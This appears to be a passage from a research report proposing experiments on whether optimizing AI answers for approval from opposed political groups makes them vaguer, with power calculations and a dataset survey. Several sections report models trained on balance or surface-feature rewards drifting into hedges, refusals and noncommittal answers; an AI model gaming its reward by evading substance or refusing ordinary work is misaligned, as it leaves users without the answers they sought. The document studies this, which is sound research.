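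SpaceXAI has released the system's prompts and the code for training the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model, and X has published the training code for ClaimOpinion. Miller and colleagues say much less about CN Grok. They write that its training uses information about what people previously found helpful, so that it produces notes people find helpful, but not whether it learned by imitating successful notes or by reinforcement learning against predicted ratings.

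The training method affects how far the model could have moved. Among human notes with enough ratings to count, 10.4% earn helpful status. A model that exactly reproduced the distribution of those notes would differ from the full distribution of human notes by at most ln(1/0.104), or about 2.3 nats. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and Li and colleagues had it in mind when they warned of bland notes in 2025. If SpaceXAI used it, the relevant details would include the strength of any KL penalty and whether the reward included the novelty bonus Li and colleagues suggested.

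Miller and colleagues measured how often notes succeed, how quickly they appear, how many people see them and how many ratings they use. A higher success rate could come from better evidence, clearer wording, a better choice of posts or leaving out claims that one side dislikes. They did not measure specificity or claim density for CN Grok before or after its special training.

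## The experiments still missing

Nobody appears to have measured whether hedging, specificity or claim density changes as AI answers are optimized harder for approval from opposed groups. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* suggests that selecting statements by agreement alone favors "anodyne" ones, because people agree more easily on abstractions than on specifics, and it calls for automatic measures of concreteness to use alongside bridging scores. Three of its authors later worked on Dong and colleagues' study, which found no positive link between ambiguity and cross-group agreement, so the bias toward anodyne statements may be weaker than they had expected.

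### The closest existing result

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing experiment in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, a small open model, for political balance. For each topic, they generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning example. A language model judged where each new answer fell between the two, and the reward was highest at the midpoint. They write that this reward alone pushes a model toward "uniform caution", meaning hedges, refusals and both-sides framing.

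To prevent this, they multiplied the balance reward by a helpfulness score that was zero for broken answers, small for noncommittal ones and large for substantive help. They also trained the model on a separate set of prompts where they rewarded only helpfulness. With the full method, the model's score for even-handed framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The language model that judged these tests was different from the one used in training, which makes it less likely that the model had just learned the training judge's quirks.

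This supports the idea that rewarding balance between two sides can leave an answer with little content. But the judge measured balance, not approval. A reward for landing midway between two examples doesn't penalize an empty answer, but people on both sides might. The test prompts also asked for one-sided writing, such as an argument that gun control is good, so an answer giving both sides counted as less helpful than it would have after a neutral question.

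Phan and colleagues also tested a few paragraphs of instructions that Anthropic publishes as a system prompt to make its Claude models even-handed. Adding the prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 raised the framing score from 39.3% to 50.8% and lowered the helpfulness score from 64.3% to 52.4%, mostly by turning fully helpful answers into partly helpful ones. A prompt can therefore produce the trade-off without any optimization, so an experiment on rewards must use the same prompt throughout.

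Researchers should count truncated answers separately from hedged ones, because they could easily mistake one for the other. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features of its text, and argues that when such a reward doesn't penalize abstaining, the best policy is to avoid committing to an answer. After training, the share of test answers in the required format fell by 79 percentage points, which accounted for the whole drop in accuracy. But in the training logs, answers ran on until they reached the length limit, so some apparent refusals to commit may be rambling that never reached a conclusion.

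### Measuring what an answer contains

Five experiments could test the hypothesis directly, and all of them need reliable measures of commitment, specificity and coverage.

Asking a language model how vague a text is may not work. Dong and colleagues tried this on university speech policies, and the ratings were only weakly related to how much people disagreed about what the policies allowed. On policies designed so that the decisive-sounding ones caused the most disagreement, the ratings nearly reversed the correct order. A measure based on a dictionary of concrete and abstract words also had little relation to how much people disagreed.

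Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, used a similar word measure in a game where people and AI agents had to agree on a description of an abstract shape. The final descriptions were less concrete when agents made up 75% of the group than when they made up 12.5% (2.72 compared with 2.99). But "concrete" here refers to things people can see or touch, so "earnings" doesn't count as concrete the way "rabbit" does, even in a sentence that gives earnings to the nearest percent.

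In a better test of specificity, based on the definition of vagueness, readers would see an answer and a list of possible findings, and mark the findings the answer rules out. For the minimum-wage question, the list might be that earnings fell, stayed the same, rose by less than 5%, or rose by 5% or more. "Earnings rose by 9%" rules out three of these, while "earnings changed" rules out one.

Researchers should test each measure on texts with known faults. *Polistemics* (2026) creates such texts by rewriting political parties' positions in five evasive styles, none of which uses an explicit hedge such as "undecided". In one example, a party's clear support for a policy becomes a statement that peace in Europe is a priority of the highest strategic importance. A good measure of specificity should detect that change, which a count of hedging words would probably miss.

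Combined quality scores can hide an increase in vagueness. *Agora* (2026) provides a rubric for scoring consensus statements independently of their popularity, and warns that a statement such as "the wage should be fair" may have high support but low quality. However, the rubric's automatic version gives separate points for specificity and for acknowledging uncertainty, so an answer that lost a figure and gained a caveat could get the same overall score.

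#### Errors in counting claims

Programs that count claims make mistakes, and the most misleading ones depend on how a claim is worded. Suppose a program finds 95% of plain claims but only 70% of hedged ones. In an answer with ten plain claims, it would find 9.5 on average. If training led the model to hedge four of those claims and remove none, the program would find 8.5. The researcher would report that the answer had lost a claim, when only its wording had changed.

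Errors in automatic claim counts could create a false effect if they depend on how answers are worded. To detect such errors, people could count the claims in a random sample of answers from every condition, without knowing which reward produced each answer. Researchers could then use these counts to correct the automatic ones separately for each condition. Errors unrelated to wording do less harm because they only make a real effect harder to see.

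#### Controlling for length

Developers often penalize length during training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, lowers the reward for overlong answers with positive scores and leaves negative scores unchanged. An experiment on whether optimizing for cross-group approval makes answers vaguer should omit such a penalty, because it is a separate incentive to drop facts.

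A minimum length does little to prevent empty text. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) sets minimums of 8 and 10, apparently in words, to keep its consensus statements meaningful, but a statement as vague as "Everyone in our city deserves a fair and decent wage" has ten words. The instruction in the system's prompt to give a very high level of detail probably does more to prevent vagueness.

Correcting for length afterwards can also mislead, because shortening an answer is one way to remove facts. If an answer shrinks from 200 words with ten claims to 100 words with five, it has lost half its claims, but its claim density is still 5 per 100 words. The safest approach is to run the experiment twice, once with answers of any length and once with only those between, say, 140 and 160 words. The first run measures the total loss, and the second measures how much of it remains when answers can't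 get much shorter.

### How many questions are enough

Comparing two sets of answers, with one answer per question, requires about this many questions in each set:

N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the number of claims and Δ is the difference to detect. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. The table uses the earlier guesses of a standard deviation of 3 claims and a correlation of −0.2 between claims and reward.

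| Comparison | Difference in claims | Questions per set |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 against unselected answers | 0.62 | 370 |
| Best of 16 against unselected answers | 1.06 | 126 |
| Best of 1,000 against unselected answers | 1.94 | 38 |
| Reinforcement learning at 10 nats against the original model | 2.68 | 20 |
| Two rewards that differ by half a claim | 0.50 | 565 |

The last row matters most because the hypothesis is specifically about agreement-based rewards. A study with 126 questions could show that selection removes claims but be too small to show whether the choice of reward matters. Random counting errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 claims would raise every figure in the last column by a quarter.

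A nonsignificant result wouldn't count against the hypothesis, since a small study can easily miss a real effect. The researcher should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then check whether the data rule it out. If the smallest loss that matters is half a claim and the true difference is zero, 565 questions per set give an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval excludes a loss that large.

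### Experiment 1: rerank one pool of answers

One model, using one prompt, writes 1,000 answers to each question. A reward model predicts how much groups L and R would approve of each answer. The researcher then picks the best of n answers, for n from 1 to 1,000, under each of four rewards: one group's approval, the mean, the minimum and a bridging score. Every reward chooses from the same answers and has the same KL limit at a given n, so any difference between the chosen answers comes from how the reward combines the predictions.

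The researcher should run the single-group reward once for L and once for R, because each group may welcome a different number of the available facts. If L and R are equally large and sit at opposite ends of the viewpoint scale, the bridging score ranks answers exactly as the mean does, because the Community Notes formula attributes the whole gap between the groups to viewpoint. To make the comparison informative, the researcher could give the formula an uneven mix of simulated raters, like the mix often found on Community Notes, and check how often the rewards choose different answers before paying anyone to count claims.

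A large pool also removes much of the noise. Instead of drawing one set of four answers, the researcher can average over every possible set of four. If N answers are ranked from worst to best, the one in position k is the best of a random n with probability

C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 1,000 and n = 4, the top answer has a probability of 0.4% and the one in the middle has 0.05%. The average therefore draws on hundreds of answers per question. Suppose the true loss varies between questions with a standard deviation of one claim. About 20 questions would then be enough to detect an average loss of 0.62 claims, though a study of 20 questions would cover few subjects. At n = 1,000 there is only one possible set, so this advantage disappears.

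The hypothesis would lose support if specificity and coverage held steady or improved under the groups' minimum approval as n grew. It would also lose support if they fell just as fast under one group's approval, since the cause would then be something reward models reward in general. Researchers should also record which side each claim favors, because answers chosen for one group's approval might keep more claims by being partisan.

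### Experiment 2: train on the same rewards

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning could teach a model to state an unwelcome fact in a way that both groups accept, or to evade the question in a way that no ordinary draft does. To test this, a researcher would train copies of one model on the same four rewards and save each copy at 1, 3, 10 and 30 nats of KL divergence. People from both groups who had no part in training the reward model would then rate the answers.

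Each reward needs several training runs, because testing one trained model on a thousand questions can measure that model precisely but can't show whether another run with the same reward would have turned out differently. If the minimum produced vaguer answers in one run and more detailed ones in the next, the average over questions from either run alone would be misleading.

Detailed answers at 30 nats would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if the fresh raters in the less satisfied group approved of them more than of the original model's answers. If approval did not rise, the training may have failed to optimize for agreement, and unchanged content would not count for or against the hypothesis.

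Another set of runs could multiply the minimum approval score across the two groups by a score for substance, as Phan and colleagues did with balance. If those answers kept more facts and both groups approved of them just as much, then the facts were not what had prevented agreement.

### Experiment 3: let real panels choose

The first two experiments can't fully separate a reward model's mistakes from a preference people really have. To do that, panels from both groups would rate the same 16 answers the reward model scored. The researcher would then compare the answer with the highest minimum approval in the model's predictions to the answer with the highest minimum approval in the panels' ratings.

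If only the reward model selected thin answers, predicting the panels' approval more accurately should fix the problem. If the panels chose thin answers too, approval would be the wrong target. If the panels' choices were as specific and complete as an average draft, the claim that people on both sides prefer thin answers would be wrong, at least for those questions.

Approval ratings from real panels also contain error. If individual approval varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average of 20 people has a standard error of 0.07, which could easily exceed the difference between two good drafts. Part of the highest-rated answer's score would then be due to luck. Splitting each panel, so that one half chooses the answer and the other half provides the approval figure, solves part of this problem.

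Each person should also rate more than a handful of answers. When Blair and Larson compared predicted and actual approval, each of their 42 participants rated five statements. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5. One person's correlation is therefore almost uninformative, and even the average across participants is uncertain.

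This is the most expensive of the five designs. It needs 80,640 ratings, with 20 raters from each side rating 16 answers to each of 126 questions. That is 2.7 times the 29,736 evaluations of answers by participants in the study by Stray and colleagues.

An extra panel could test whether people object to omissions once they know about them. Its members would read a list of the relevant facts before rating the answers. If they approved of answers that left facts out much less than the ordinary panel did, the ordinary panel's approval had depended on not knowing what was missing.

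### Experiment 4: compare settled and open questions

Researchers could use pairs of questions on the same subject to distinguish evasive hedging from warranted hedging. In the speed-limit example, "Did recorded injuries fall in the year after the change?" has a settled answer, but "Did the new limit cause the fall?" doesn't. Specialists would classify the evidence before the model answered and without seeing any approval ratings.

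The set should include questions about settled facts, some that L dislikes, some that R dislikes and some that neither minds. The researcher would put these questions to the models from the second experiment and measure the share of claims that are hedged. If the hypothesis is right, stronger optimization will increase hedging on settled facts, mainly those that one group dislikes. If hedging increased only on open questions, the reward would be improving the answers.

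Suppose a model hedges 10% of settled claims before training and 20% afterwards. Detecting that change would take about 196 claims from each version if the claims were independent, but a model that hedges one claim is more likely to hedge others in the same answer. With five claims per answer and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the number rises to about 430 claims, or 86 answers, from each version.

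The researcher has to measure coverage here too, since a model can't hedge a fact that it no longer mentions.

### Experiment 5: examine the Community Writer's paired notes

The Community Writer could publish a note from each of its two language models on a random 10% of posts, giving researchers pairs of notes written for real readers. Because the notes are short, the number of claims per note might have a standard deviation of only one. About 390 pairs would be enough to detect an average difference of 0.2 claims, even if the two notes in a pair were no more alike in length or detail than notes from different pairs.

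An outsider may be able to find some of these pairs. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer's published code lists the accounts it uses. Some posts have two of its notes because it revised the first, but revisions come at least an hour later, whereas paired notes should appear close together. SpaceXAI would probably still have to confirm which model wrote each note.

The random choice determined only whether Grok 4.20's note could appear. The two models still differ in their prompts and perhaps their origins, and the same filters screened both sets of drafts.

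SpaceXAI could remove most of these problems by running CN Grok and the model it was trained from on the same posts, each with both prompts, and saving every draft before filtering. If CN Grok's drafts contained as many specific claims as the original model's under either prompt, that would be evidence against the idea that training on community approval removes content. The published pairs alone offer only a hint either way.

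### Data and code that already exist

These experiments need many answers to the same factual question, rated by people whose position on the issue is known. No public dataset appears to have all of this. The best starting point is PARETO, which Stray and colleagues released with their study of political neutrality. Two other datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, were built to study how preferences differ between populations, such as those of different countries, but Stray and colleagues explain why they don't suit this purpose.

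| Data or code | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| PARETO | 1,600 AI answers to 200 prompts, with each rater's position on the issue | Factual questions, raters outside the United States, and more than eight answers per prompt |
| PRISM | Ratings of AI answers from varied populations | Shared prompts and raters' positions on issues |
| Community Alignment | Ratings of AI answers from varied populations | Political prompts |
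| Pol.is consultations | Public votes that divide participants into opposed groups | AI-written answers and any optimization |
| Habermas Machine data | AI-written group statements on eight topics, with agreement ratings | A checklist of relevant facts |
| Community Notes data | Ratings of factual notes, with viewpoints inferred from past ratings | Drafts that writers never submitted |
| Community Writer code | Prompts, and training code for the models that choose posts and delete notes | The rejected drafts |
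| Dong and colleagues' package | Code for measuring ambiguity in proposals | A version for factual claims |

PARETO has about 19 evaluations per answer, or roughly nine from each side, so its average for any single answer is imprecise. Each participant also saw only one answer per issue, so a researcher could train a reward model to predict the ratings but couldn't tell from the data which of two answers the same person preferred.

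Community Notes has far more ratings and deals with facts, but X's terms prohibit using its content to train a "foundation or frontier model". A researcher would need to check whether this prohibition covers a small model trained for an experiment. Reranking existing drafts doesn't train a language model, but scoring them still requires a reward model.

The missing dataset could reuse much of PARETO's method. Stray and colleagues have released their survey materials and name factual disputes as a subject for future work. A new version would replace questions such as whether people favor carbon taxes with questions about what happened after a government introduced one. Specialists would agree on a checklist of findings before anyone rated an answer.
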